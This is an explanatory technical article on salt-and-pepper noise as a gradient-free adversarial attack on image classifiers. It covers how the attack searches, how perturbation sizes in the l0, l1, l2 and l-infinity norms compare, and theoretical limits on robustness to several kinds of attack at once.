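# Salt-and-pepper noise attacks on neural-network classifiers and their use in measuring l1 robustness

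## Salt-and-pepper noise and how robustness is measured

Salt-and-pepper noise corrupts an image by turning scattered pixels black or white and leaving the rest unchanged. Engineers use it to test image filters. In machine learning, it also serves as an attack on image classifiers. A program gradually adds noise to a picture that the classifier labels correctly until the label becomes wrong. The attack requires no knowledge of how the classifier works. Because the noise changes few pixels but changes them a lot, the attack can test whether a model hardened against small changes to every pixel also withstands large changes to a few, and it takes little computation. It is also used to measure robustness in the l1 norm, one of several measures of the size of a change.

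### The noise and its causes

The usual mathematical model appears in Chan, Ho and Nikolova (2004), in *Salt-and-Pepper Noise Removal by Median-type Noise Detectors and Detail-preserving Regularization*. Each pixel takes the lowest allowed value with one probability, takes the highest with another, and otherwise stays as it was. The two probabilities add up to the noise level. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, make them equal, which leaves a single number to choose, the noise density p. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a value xᵢ then becomes

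- 0 (pepper) with probability p/2,
- 1 (salt) with probability p/2,
- xᵢ, as before, with probability 1 − p.

At p = 0.1, the noise replaces about 1,000 of the 10,000 values in a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, half of them with black and half with white. Colour images store three values per pixel (red, green and blue). If the noise is applied to each value separately, replacing one value usually tints the pixel instead of turning it black or white. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, call their colour analogue impulse noise. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so fewer values can change than are replaced.

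Chan and colleagues list malfunctioning pixels in camera sensors, faulty memory locations and transmission through a noisy channel as physical causes of salt-and-pepper noise. According to *Images Noise Reduction*, a set of lecture notes from Simon Fraser University, a dead sensor element produces a black pixel and one stuck at its maximum produces a white pixel. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Noise in Images* (2007) illustrate transmission errors with an image that has eight bits per pixel. An error in the lowest bit changes the pixel by 1 step out of 255, which nobody will notice, while an error in the highest bit changes it by 128. The larger error can put a dark speck in a white area, but it turns 255 into 127, which is mid-grey, so the formula idealises this kind of fault. The Simon Fraser notes add that salt-and-pepper noise is very common in simulations but not often seen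 in real images, so a noise test may be a poor stand-in for real camera faults. The standard remedy is a median filter, which replaces a pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

### Perturbations and their four sizes

An image classifier is a function that turns n pixel values into one score per class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses F(x) for the network's output, a list of probabilities, and C(x) for the predicted label, the class with the largest probability. The perturbation δ is the altered input minus the original, x′ − x. An adversarial example is an altered input that is close to the original but gets a wrong label.

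The altered input must also be a valid image, so every value xᵢ + δᵢ must stay between 0 and 1, a requirement called the box constraint. Salt-and-pepper noise always satisfies it because it only changes values to 0 or 1.

"Close" needs a definition, and the choice makes a great deal of difference. Take an image of five grey pixels in which the noise strikes the first with salt and the third and fourth with pepper:

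| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| After noise | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Perturbation | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Four measures of size are in common use:

- The l0 size is the number of changed values. Here it is 2, since the hit on the fourth pixel had no effect.
- The l1 size is the sum of the absolute changes: 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3.
- The l2 size is the Euclidean length: √(0.8² + 0.5²) = √0.89 ≈ 0.94.
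- The l-infinity size is the largest single change: 0.8.

Brightening all five original pixels by 0.1 instead raises the l0 size to 5, the maximum, but lowers the l1 size to 0.5, the l2 size to about 0.22 and the l-infinity size to 0.1. Because the box constraint prevents any value from moving by more than 1, the l1 size of a perturbation never exceeds its l0 size.

Published perturbation sizes do not all follow the same conventions. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three values differs. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a Python toolbox for running attacks, counts every value that differs, so the same perturbation can have an l0 size up to three times as large. It also provides a mean absolute distance, which is the l1 size divided by the number of values. In the five-pixel example, the l1 size is 1.3 and the mean absolute distance is 0.26.

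### Random corruption and attack

Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption robustness, which is average accuracy over corruptions as they might occur in the world, from adversarial robustness, which is accuracy under the worst small perturbation. Salt-and-pepper noise can be used to test either. To test corruption robustness, an experimenter draws one noise pattern per image and counts the errors. To test adversarial robustness, the experimenter runs an attack that draws many patterns for the same image and records a failure if any causes an error.

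Average accuracy under random noise can be much higher than accuracy against an attacker who tries many noise patterns. If a classifier errs on 1% of noise patterns at some density for every image, its average accuracy at that density is 99%. But an attacker who tries 500 independent patterns per image will find an error on any given image with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A reported accuracy "under salt-and-pepper noise" therefore means little without the number of patterns tried per image.

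Random draws can also miss errors. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. They recommend random search as a sanity check on other attacks, which need improvement if random search finds errors they missed.

### Threat models, scores and upper bounds

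A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which describes what the classifier is supposed to be robust to. Carlini and colleagues include the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in the threat model. For image classifiers, the capabilities usually consist of a norm and a radius ε. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defended models, defines the threat model as the set of allowed perturbations. One such set is all perturbations of l-infinity size at most 0.1.

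Radii in different norms are not interchangeable, and even within one norm a radius can be too large to be meaningful. At an l-infinity radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues also insist that an attack stay within the threat model stated for the defence. An error found outside that threat model is useful information about the classifier, but it does not break the defence. The salt-and-pepper perturbation in the table has l-infinity size 0.8, so an error there would not contradict a claim of robustness up to 0.1, though it would show how limited that claim is.

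Two robustness scores are common. Robust accuracy at radius ε is, ideally, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. In practice, it is the share still classified correctly after the attacks the evaluators tried. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) recommend plotting this share against the radius instead of picking one value, because two models' curves can cross, in which case their ranking depends on the radius. The other score, the median adversarial distance, is the median across images of the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It suits attacks with no fixed radius, such as adding noise until the label changes. Such an attack should eventually succeed on every image, so its success rate doesn't distinguish between models, but the distance it needed does. Half of the images fail at or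 below the median distance, some perhaps far below it, and the median doesn't show how far.

The measured median distance and robust accuracy are upper bounds on their true values, because an attack may miss the smallest change that causes an error. Suppose an attack on five images finds errors at l1 distances of 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20. The median is 8, and robust accuracy at radius 10 is two out of five, or 40%. If a better attack then finds an error on the fourth image at distance 6, the median drops to 6 and the robust accuracy to 20%. Further attacks can lower the scores but never raise them, because the evaluator keeps the smallest distance found for each image.

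An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone. A lower bound on robustness requires a proof that no allowed perturbation works. Carlini and Wagner describe this approach as sound but substantially harder to put into practice. Carlini and colleagues advise running several dissimilar attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each image. Averaging each attack's results over the whole dataset and then picking the best attack is a weaker test, because different images may be vulnerable to different attacks.

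### Attacks with and without gradients

Most strong attacks use the model's gradient, the list of numbers that describes how its loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) responds to a small change in each pixel. The standard example is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step for the l-infinity norm as

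xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where L is the loss, θ the model's weights, y the correct label and α the step size. Every pixel moves by α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then returns the result to the allowed set, which for l-infinity means clipping each value to within ε of the original. The attack repeats this many times, usually from a random starting point. Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop: PGD perturbs each batch of training images, and the weights then adjust to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In symbols, training looks for the θ that minimises the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum running over the allowed perturbations δ. The set of allowed perturbations is part of the objective. Mądry and colleagues used l-infinity balls, and nothing in the formula asks for robustness outside them.

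*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by what they need: gradients, the model's scores, training data for building a substitute model, or only the final label, in which case the attack is called decision-based. The paper's own Boundary Attack starts from a random image that the model already misclassifies and moves towards the original in random steps, rejecting any that would restore the correct label. Repeated salt-and-pepper noise is also decision-based, as is the Pointwise Attack, which starts from salt-and-pepper noise and restores every original pixel it can while keeping the image misclassified. Because a label carries little information, these attacks generally need many more queries to the model than gradient-based ones.

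Salt-and-pepper attacks are mainly useful to an evaluator for exposing gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead gradient-based attacks even though misclassified inputs exist nearby. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines masking geometrically, as a failure of the local gradient to align usefully with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. It also lists masking among the most common reasons that a defence appears effective but is later broken. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe several causes. For example, a processing step may have no usable derivative, or the model may randomise its input so that the gradient changes from one query to the next. PGD then moves in unhelpful directions or stops making progress, and the measured robust accuracy is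 too high.

A decision-based attack does not use the gradient, so this kind of masking does not stop it. Carlini and colleagues consider it strong evidence of masking when white-box attacks, which have full access to the model, do worse than gradient-free ones, because an attacker with more information should do at least as well. The check is not foolproof, because gradient-free attacks can also fail, and they noted in 2019 that the most common cause was randomised models.

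### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Most experiments on this subject use two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) lists their dimensions. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in greyscale, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, each 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel, or 3,072 values. Its ten classes are animals and vehicles.

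MNIST and CIFAR-10 also differ in how their pixel values are distributed. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that in an average MNIST image over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Salt or pepper noise either leaves a pixel at 0 or 1 unchanged or moves it across the full range. CIFAR-10 values are spread over the whole range. *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (2020) calls them normally distributed, which can be only roughly true because they are confined between 0 and 1. Both salt and pepper change a mid-grey value by about half the range.

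## How the attack searches for errors and how large its changes are

For each test image x, an evaluator would like to know the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *Foolbox* writes this as

ρ(x) = min d(x, x + δ),

where d is the chosen distance measure and the minimum runs over every δ for which the classifier mislabels x + δ. Finding the exact minimum is close to impossible in practice, and the salt-and-pepper attack approximates it in about the simplest way there is, by raising the noise density until the label changes.

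### The salt-and-pepper search

Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, the documentation of the toolbox's first version, gives the attack two settings: the number of densities to try between 0 and 1 (100 by default) and the number of repetitions (10). Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.salt_pepper* (2019), part of a robustness benchmark, has the same two settings and shows the whole procedure:

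1. Divide the densities from 0 to 1 into equal steps and start with the lowest density above 0.
2. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Turn the pixel black if u is below p/2 and white if u is at least 1 − p/2.
3. Measure the distance from the original image. If an earlier error was at least as close, skip this candidate without querying the model and go to the next density.
4. Otherwise, query the model. If the label is still correct, go to the next density and draw fresh noise.
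5. If the label is wrong, store the image and its distance and end the sweep. Cap the next sweep at 1.2 times the density that has just succeeded.
6. Start again from the lowest density, for ten sweeps in all.

The cap in step 5 is a little above the last success because a higher density does not always produce a larger perturbation. On MNIST, noise at 5% density replaces 39 of the 784 pixels on average, and 6% replaces 47. But the count varies between draws, and in slightly under a fifth of cases a draw at 6% replaces fewer pixels than a draw at 5%.

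The distance measure determines which error counts as the closest. Foolbox's first version uses the mean squared distance by default, which ranks perturbations by l2 size. Suppose one sweep finds an error with 5 full flips from black to white, and another finds one with 12 grey values that each moved by 0.5. The first has an l1 size of 5 and an l2 size of 2.24, and the second has an l1 size of 6 and an l2 size of 1.73. Under the default measure the search keeps the second, although the first is closer in l1. An evaluator who wants l1 distances should select the mean absolute distance. The choice makes no difference on a black-and-white image, because every change has size 1 and both measures depend only on the number of changes.

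A sweep can also fail to find an error at any density. If a classifier labels pure noise as an 8, for example, pictures of 8s may keep their label even at the highest density. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) record a failed attack as an infinite distance and an image that the model already misclassifies as a distance of 0. The median can still be finite with these values included, whereas a single infinite distance would make an average infinite.

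### Why the search repeats

If 1% of noise patterns at some density fool a model on a given image, ten independent draws have about a 9.6% chance of finding an error, and it takes 69 draws to reach a 50% chance.

The search makes only one draw at each density in a sweep, but draws at neighbouring densities act much like repeated tries. If the 1% rate held at every density from 1% to 10%, a sweep in steps of one percentage point would make ten draws in that range and find an error 9.6% of the time. Ten such sweeps would find at least one about 63% of the time. The cap improves the odds further because, after a success at 20%, the next sweep fits its 100 steps between 0 and 24% and so makes about four times as many draws at low densities as the first sweep did.

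A finer grid therefore makes the attack stronger as well as more precise. With the defaults in Foolbox's first version, the search makes at most 1,000 queries per image. Baidu's search defaults to one step per pixel, up to 10,000 steps. That gives 784 densities on MNIST and 1,024 on CIFAR-10, so ten sweeps can take up to 10,240 queries per CIFAR-10 image. The same model would tend to look less robust under Baidu's search.

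By default, however, Baidu's code stops at the first error. Very dense noise fools most classifiers on most images, so the first sweep usually produces an error, and the distance comes from that sweep alone. The other nine sweeps are used only for images on which the first one failed.

Other versions differ more. Foolbox's current documentation lists 1,000 steps and no separate number of repetitions. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.salt_and_pepper_attack* (2019) replaces the upward sweep with a binary search that starts at a density of 50%, then goes lower after an error and higher after a correct label. A binary search is efficient when each density either always or never fools the model. Here the noise is random, so one draw at 50% that happens not to fool the model sends the search to 75%. By default, the code also writes −1 instead of 0 for black and then applies l2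 normalisation to the whole image, which can change values the noise did not touch. The result is not strictly salt-and-pepper noise, and the size formulas below do not apply to it.

*Foolbox* cites such differences between implementations as one reason for creating the toolbox, and asks users to report the version number and every non-default setting with their results. For this attack, the number of draws is probably the most important of those settings.

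### Colour channels

Baidu's code draws one random number per pixel and uses it for the red, green and blue channels, so a changed pixel turns fully black or fully white. Foolbox does the same by default, but users can turn this option off. Huawei's version draws a separate number for each channel of each pixel, which mostly produces tinted pixels.

The choice barely affects the l1 size, but it matters for an l0 size counted per pixel, the convention that Croce (2019) adopts in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. At 1% density on a CIFAR-10 image, the noise replaces on average:

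| | Pixels struck | Values struck |
|---|---|---|
| Channels change together | 10.2 | 30.7 |
| Channels change separately | 30.4 | 30.7 |

The claims "the model fails after 10 changed pixels" and "the model fails after 30 changed pixels" can thus describe the same density. Counting pixels suits Croce's physical interpretation of l0 attacks as a test of what happens when pixels fail or dirt covers part of a windshield. Counting values is more convenient for comparisons with l1 sizes, so the rest of this section uses that count.

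### The Pointwise Attack

Some of the changes made by salt-and-pepper noise push the classifier towards an error, but most either push it the other way or have little effect. Schott and colleagues introduced the Pointwise Attack to remove these unnecessary changes. It restores pixels to their original values until restoring any more would undo the error.

That describes the first stage, which reduces the l0 size. The code has a second. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.pointwise_attack* (2019) shows both:

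1. **Restoring.** The program goes through the changed values in random order. It restores one and queries the model. If the error persists, it keeps the restoration and begins a new round in a new random order. If the error disappears, it puts the noise back and tries the next value.
2. **Shrinking.** For each value that it could not restore, the program looks for a compromise between the noise and the original. It tries the midpoint, keeps whichever half of the interval still contains the switch from a wrong label to a right one, and halves again, ten times in all. The value ends up as close to the original as the error allows, to within about a thousandth of the gap.

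The second stage usually reduces the l1 and l2 sizes of the change without affecting its l0 size. This is one reason an attack designed for l0 can also be used to test l1 robustness.

The number of changed values left at the end of the attack can depend on the order in which it tries to restore them. Suppose the correct class leads its rival by 1.0, and noise has flipped four values, A to D, from black to white. The flips reduce the lead by 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively, or 1.8 in total, so the model misclassifies the image. If the attack tries A first, it can restore that value because the other three flips still reduce the lead by 1.1. It can then restore nothing else, and ends with three changed values. If it tries D and then C, it can restore both and ends with only A and B changed, which is the true minimum here. Repeated runs help, and Schott and colleagues report their l0 results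 under the name "Pointwise Attack 10x", which suggests ten runs per image.

With A and B left, the reduction is 1.2, which is 0.2 more than necessary. The second stage can remove this surplus by shrinking A's change to about 71% of its size, which lowers the l1 size from 2 to about 1.7, or by shrinking B's change to 60%, which lowers it to 1.6. Either option uses up the whole surplus, so the other value must keep its full change.

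Huawei's program allows 1,000 rounds per stage by default and restores at most one value per round. If the starting noise has changed 1,500 values of a CIFAR-10 image, at least 500 are still changed when the second stage begins. Robust models need denser starting noise, so this limit is most likely to affect their results, and it would make them look more robust than they are.

The program handles each colour channel's value separately, so it can restore the red channel of a white speck and leave green and blue at their maximum. An attack that starts with black and white specks may therefore end with coloured ones.

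### The expected l1 size

The l1 size of salt-and-pepper noise follows from a short calculation. A value x turns black with probability p/2, which changes it by x, and white with probability p/2, which changes it by 1 − x. The expected change is

(p/2) · x + (p/2) · (1 − x) = p/2.

The expected l1 size of the change to an image with d values is pd/2, regardless of the image's content. Pepper changes a dark value only a little and salt changes it a lot, while the reverse is true of a bright value, so brightness cancels out of the average.

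This makes it possible to translate an l1 radius into a noise density. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, used an l1 radius of 10 on MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10, and Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, also took 12 for CIFAR-10. Setting pd/2 equal to the radius gives

- for MNIST, p = 20/784, or about 2.6%;
- for CIFAR-10, p = 24/3,072, or about 0.8%.

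These amounts of noise are very small. They replace 20 values in an MNIST image and 24 in a CIFAR-10 image, or 8 pixels if the channels change together. Papers on image filters often use 10% salt-and-pepper noise, which has an expected l1 size of 39 on MNIST and 154 on CIFAR-10, far above these radii.

The same l1 size can come from different numbers and sizes of changes on the two datasets. Most MNIST pixels are black or white, so about half of the 20 hits leave a pixel unchanged and the other half flip it between black and white, which gives an l0 size of about 10. On a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, all 24 hits change a value, each by 0.5.

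The formula gives the average l1 size, and individual draws vary around it. On a black-and-white MNIST image at 2.6% density, the l1 size has a standard deviation of about 3, and roughly four draws in ten exceed 10. An evaluator who wants robust accuracy at a given l1 radius must therefore measure each perturbation and discard those that are too large, rather than rely on choosing the matching density.

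### Comparison with the l-infinity and l2 limits

Croce and Hein give 0.5 as the standard l2 radius and 8/255 (about 0.031) as the standard l-infinity radius. The following table compares several perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image with these radii.

| Perturbation | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual radius | – | 12 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 1 value from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
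| 12 values from black to white | 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| 24 mid-grey values to black or white | 24 | 12 | 2.45 | 0.5 |
| 3,060 values by 1/255 | 3,060 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| All 3,072 values by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

A single full flip uses a twelfth of the l1 budget, but it is twice the l2 radius and about 32 times the l-infinity radius of 8/255. Changing one mid-grey value to black just fits within the l2 limit, but it is about 16 times the change the l-infinity limit allows. Two such changes exceed the l2 limit as well. Salt-and-pepper noise can stay within the l-infinity limit only if every value it changes was already within 8/255 of black or white and moved to the nearer end.

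In the other direction, a change of 8/255 to every value is allowed in the l-infinity threat model but has eight times the allowed l1 size. An attacker who respects both limits can change at most 382 values by the full 8/255. So neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other. The same is true of the l1 and l2 sets, because a perturbation of l2 size 0.5 spread evenly over all the values has an l1 size of nearly 28.

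The comparison is similar on MNIST, where Maini and colleagues use an l-infinity radius of 0.3 and an l2 radius of 2.0. One full flip is more than three times the l-infinity limit, and the l2 limit allows four. Changing all 784 values by 0.3, if the box constraint allowed it, would have an l1 size of 235, compared with the l1 limit of 10.

By this arithmetic, a model trained to withstand one of these sets has not been trained directly on most of the others, though it may still withstand them.

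### What l0 and l1 have in common

The l1 size of a perturbation never exceeds its l0 size, so every perturbation with an l0 size of 12 or less is inside the l1 threat model of radius 12. A model that withstood all l1 perturbations up to 12 would therefore also withstand arbitrary changes to any 12 values, or to any four colour pixels. If changing 12 or fewer values causes an error on an image, the model is not robust on that image at l1 radius 12, even if the attacker was aiming only for a small l0 size.

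But the l1 threat model includes much more than changes to a few pixels. In the second-to-last row of the table, 3,060 of the 3,072 values change by 1/255, the smallest step an eight-bit image can represent, and the l1 size is also exactly 12. A salt-and-pepper search at a low density won't produce anything like this change. The Pointwise Attack won't either, because it can only shrink or undo changes that the noise has made. A classifier that first smoothed away isolated specks might classify images correctly under thousands of noise patterns and still fail on a faint change to the whole image. This is partly why a failed salt-and-pepper attack is weak evidence of l1 robustness.

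### The best l1 attack on a linear model

The l1 limit allows both kinds of change, and for a linear model we can determine exactly which is more dangerous. Let wᵢ be how much the loss changes per unit increase in the i-th input value, so that a perturbation δ changes the loss by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d. The attacker wants the δ that raises the loss most with an l1 size of at most ε.

Without the box constraint, the solution is to spend everything on the value with the largest weight. At ε = 12 this would move one value by 12, which no image permits. Croce and Hein solve the problem with the constraint included, in their Proposition 2.2. In words:

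1. For each value, work out its room to move in the harmful direction. This is 1 − xᵢ if wᵢ is positive and xᵢ if it is negative.
2. Rank the values by the absolute size of their weights, largest first. (The printed proposition has this ordering the wrong way round.)
3. Go down the list and move each value as far as it can go, to black or white, until the budget runs out. The last value may get only part of its move.

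This is because each unit of l1 budget used on coordinate i produces an increase of |wᵢ|. Moving budget from one coordinate to another whose weight is larger in magnitude, and which still has room to change, therefore never reduces the total increase.

Take the five grey pixels from the previous section, with made-up weights and a budget of 1.3, the l1 size of the random noise in that example:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
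|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weight | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Room to move | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Best change | +0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel 2 has the largest weight and turns black, a change of 0.9. Pixel 4 has the next largest weight but is already black, so it cannot get darker. Pixel 1 gets the remaining 0.4 of the allowed l1 change, which brings it to 0.6, partway to white. The loss rises by 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.05. The random noise, which turned pixel 1 white and pixel 3 black, has the same l1 size but raises the loss by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.33.

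The best l1 attack on a linear model looks like salt-and-pepper noise, except that one changed value may be grey. Unlike with random noise, the attacker chooses the locations and colours. Both change about the same number of values. For pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, Croce and Hein find that the best step changes somewhat more than 2ε values on average (about 25 for ε = 12), while random noise of the same l1 size replaces 24.

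This is the best argument for treating salt-and-pepper noise as an l1 attack, but it relies on a linear approximation. For a neural network, the weights w in that approximation are the gradient at the current image, and they change as the pixels change. A perturbation that is best for the approximation may not be best for the network, so l1-APGD, the attack that Croce and Hein built on this result, recomputes the gradient at every step.

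### Twelve random flips and twelve chosen ones

To see how much the attack gains by choosing the pixels, suppose a linear model has 3,072 weights, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the image is purely black and white, so that every change is a full flip. An l1 budget of 12 then allows 12 flips.

If the attacker picks the 12 values at random, their effects on the loss partly cancel. The total effect has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5, and half of all draws lower the loss. If the attacker picks the 12 most harmful flips, their average effect is about 2.95 and the total is about 35, which is ten standard deviations above the random mean. The probability that a single random draw would do as well is roughly 10⁻²⁴.

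The best of 1,000 random draws of 12 flips raises the loss by about 11 on average, a third of what the chosen flips achieve. Adding more random flips doesn't help much either, because the standard deviation of the change in loss grows only with the square root of the number of flips. An increase of 35 is one standard deviation above the mean only with about 1,250 random flips, or 40% of the image. Random noise does even worse by comparison on a mid-grey image, where the best 24 half-size changes still raise the loss by about 35, but the standard deviation for 24 random ones is only 2.4.

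The best l-infinity attack at 8/255 raises the same model's loss on the black-and-white image by about 38. On this toy problem, an attacker who knows the weights can therefore do about as much damage at the customary l1 radius as at the customary l-infinity radius, and 12 random flips do much less damage than either attack.

The Pointwise Attack falls in between. Starting noise of 20% density flips about 307 values of the black-and-white image, and the 12 most harmful of those would raise the loss by about 26. The attack can't do better than that with 12 flips, since it never changes a value that the noise missed. It will usually do worse, because it restores values in random order and stops as soon as no single restoration preserves the error, as in the example with A and D. The loss estimates assume independent Gaussian weights, but a trained network's weights are correlated between neighbouring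 pixels, so the exact ratios probably won't carry over.

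## Theoretical reasons why l-infinity robustness may not carry over

The distribution of weights that best protects a linear model against small changes to every pixel often protects it poorly against large changes to a few. This trade-off is provably unavoidable for one artificial kind of data. MNIST networks trained against l-infinity attacks also contain a mechanism that lets salt noise through and keeps gradient attacks from finding this weakness.

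### Linear classifiers

Take a classifier that computes a score w · x + b and chooses between two classes by its sign. If the score is positive, the attacker wants to push it below zero. Ignoring the box constraint, an attack of radius r can lower the score by at most

- r times the largest absolute weight in the l1 norm, by spending everything on one value;
- r times the Euclidean length of the weights in the l2 norm, by changing each value in proportion to its weight;
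- r times the sum of the absolute weights in the l-infinity norm, by moving every value by r.

The measure of the weights in each line is called the dual of the norm that limits the attack. The score divided by this dual norm is the size of the smallest change that brings the score to zero.

Suppose two models both give a score of 0.2 to an image of four mid-grey pixels. One has concentrated weights, (1, 0, 0, 0), and the other has spread weights, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The smallest changes that bring their scores to zero are:

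| | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Spread weights | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The model with spread weights is twice as robust as the other model in l1, half as robust in l-infinity, and equally robust in l2. The factor of two is the square root of the number of pixels, so it would be about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

Training against l-infinity attacks of radius c favours concentrated weights, because the attack lowers every correct score by c times the sum of the absolute weights. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that, for logistic regression on separable data, gradient descent on the attacked examples converges to a direction that depends on c and differs from the one ordinary training finds. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) also links sparse weights to l-infinity robustness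 in linear models, and finds that dense weights can be nearly optimal for l2.

Even without attacks during training, the choice of optimiser can affect the norm in which a classifier's robustness is maximised. According to *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), when the data are linearly separable, coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, converges to a linear classifier with the greatest possible l-infinity robustness. Ordinary gradient descent does the same for l2, and sign gradient descent, which changes all weights by equal amounts, does it for l1. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) notes that the result applies only to linear models without the constant term b.

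### A theorem about one strong feature and many weak ones

A linear model might avoid the conflict by finding better weights, and a neural network might avoid it by not being linear. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data neither is possible. They took their data model from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has d + 1 features:

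- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- The weak features x₁ to x_d are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

With d = 10,000 and α = 2, each weak feature has a mean of 0.02 or −0.02. Its sign matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But for a positive label the sum of all the weak features has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time. Let p₀ be 97.7% as well, so that the strong feature alone is just as accurate. Under the worst attacks of each kind, the accuracies are:

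| Classifier | No attack | l-infinity, radius 0.04 | l1, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Sign of the weak features' sum | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The l-infinity attack moves every weak feature by 0.04, which takes the mean of the sum from 200 to −200, but it moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.96. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes the same danger for any model that relies on many weak features. The l1 attack can lower the sum by at most 2, which hardly matters next to 200, but it can also take the strong feature from 1 to −1.

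Theorem 1 implies that no classifier can be robust to both attacks when the l-infinity radius is 2η and the l1 radius is 2, because every classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least one half. A classifier that always answers +1 matches this bound. Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations.

The proof shows that the two attacks can make examples of opposite classes look the same:

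1. Take examples labelled +1 and subtract 2η from every weak feature, as the l-infinity attack allows. The strong feature still points to +1, while the weak features now have the distribution that belongs to −1.
2. Take examples labelled −1 and reverse the strong feature, as the l1 attack allows. The strong feature now points to +1, and the weak features still have the distribution that belongs to −1.
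3. The two groups now have identical distributions, so any classifier answers +1 equally often in both. Call this share p₊₋. The answer +1 is right for the first group and wrong for the second.
4. Swap the labels and repeat. Call the share of +1 answers in this mirror-image case p₋₊.

The accuracy is then ½(1 + p₊₋ − p₋₊) under the l-infinity attack and ½(1 − p₊₋ + p₋₊) under the l1 attack. The two add up to 1, and stronger attacks within the same radii can only lower them. A classifier with 90% robust accuracy in l-infinity therefore has at most 10% in l1. Since the proof assumes nothing about the classifier, a larger network or more training data would not raise this limit.

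### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem depends on its radii. Lower the l-infinity radius in the example from 0.04 to 0.03, and the attack can no longer fully reverse the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh show that a classifier can then achieve some robustness to both attacks, even if the l1 radius rises to 3. Theirs uses the sign of

3 · sign(x₀) + 0.02 · (x₁ + … + x_d).

However far the attacker moves the strong feature, its contribution can only go from 3 to −3. When the attacker may choose either attack, this classifier errs on about a third of examples, while no linear classifier can beat guessing. But an attacker who mixes the two attacks can move every feature's mean to zero with two thirds of the l-infinity budget and a third of the l1 budget, which leaves the example with no information about the label.

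The theorem also depends on having only one strong feature. A majority vote among 25 independent strong features, each right 97.7% of the time, would be almost perfect under both of the original attacks, because an l-infinity change of 0.04 can't reverse any of them and an l1 change of 2 can reverse only one. Objects in photographs cover many pixels, which gives some reason to expect photographs to be more like the case with 25 strong features, but this is an empirical question.

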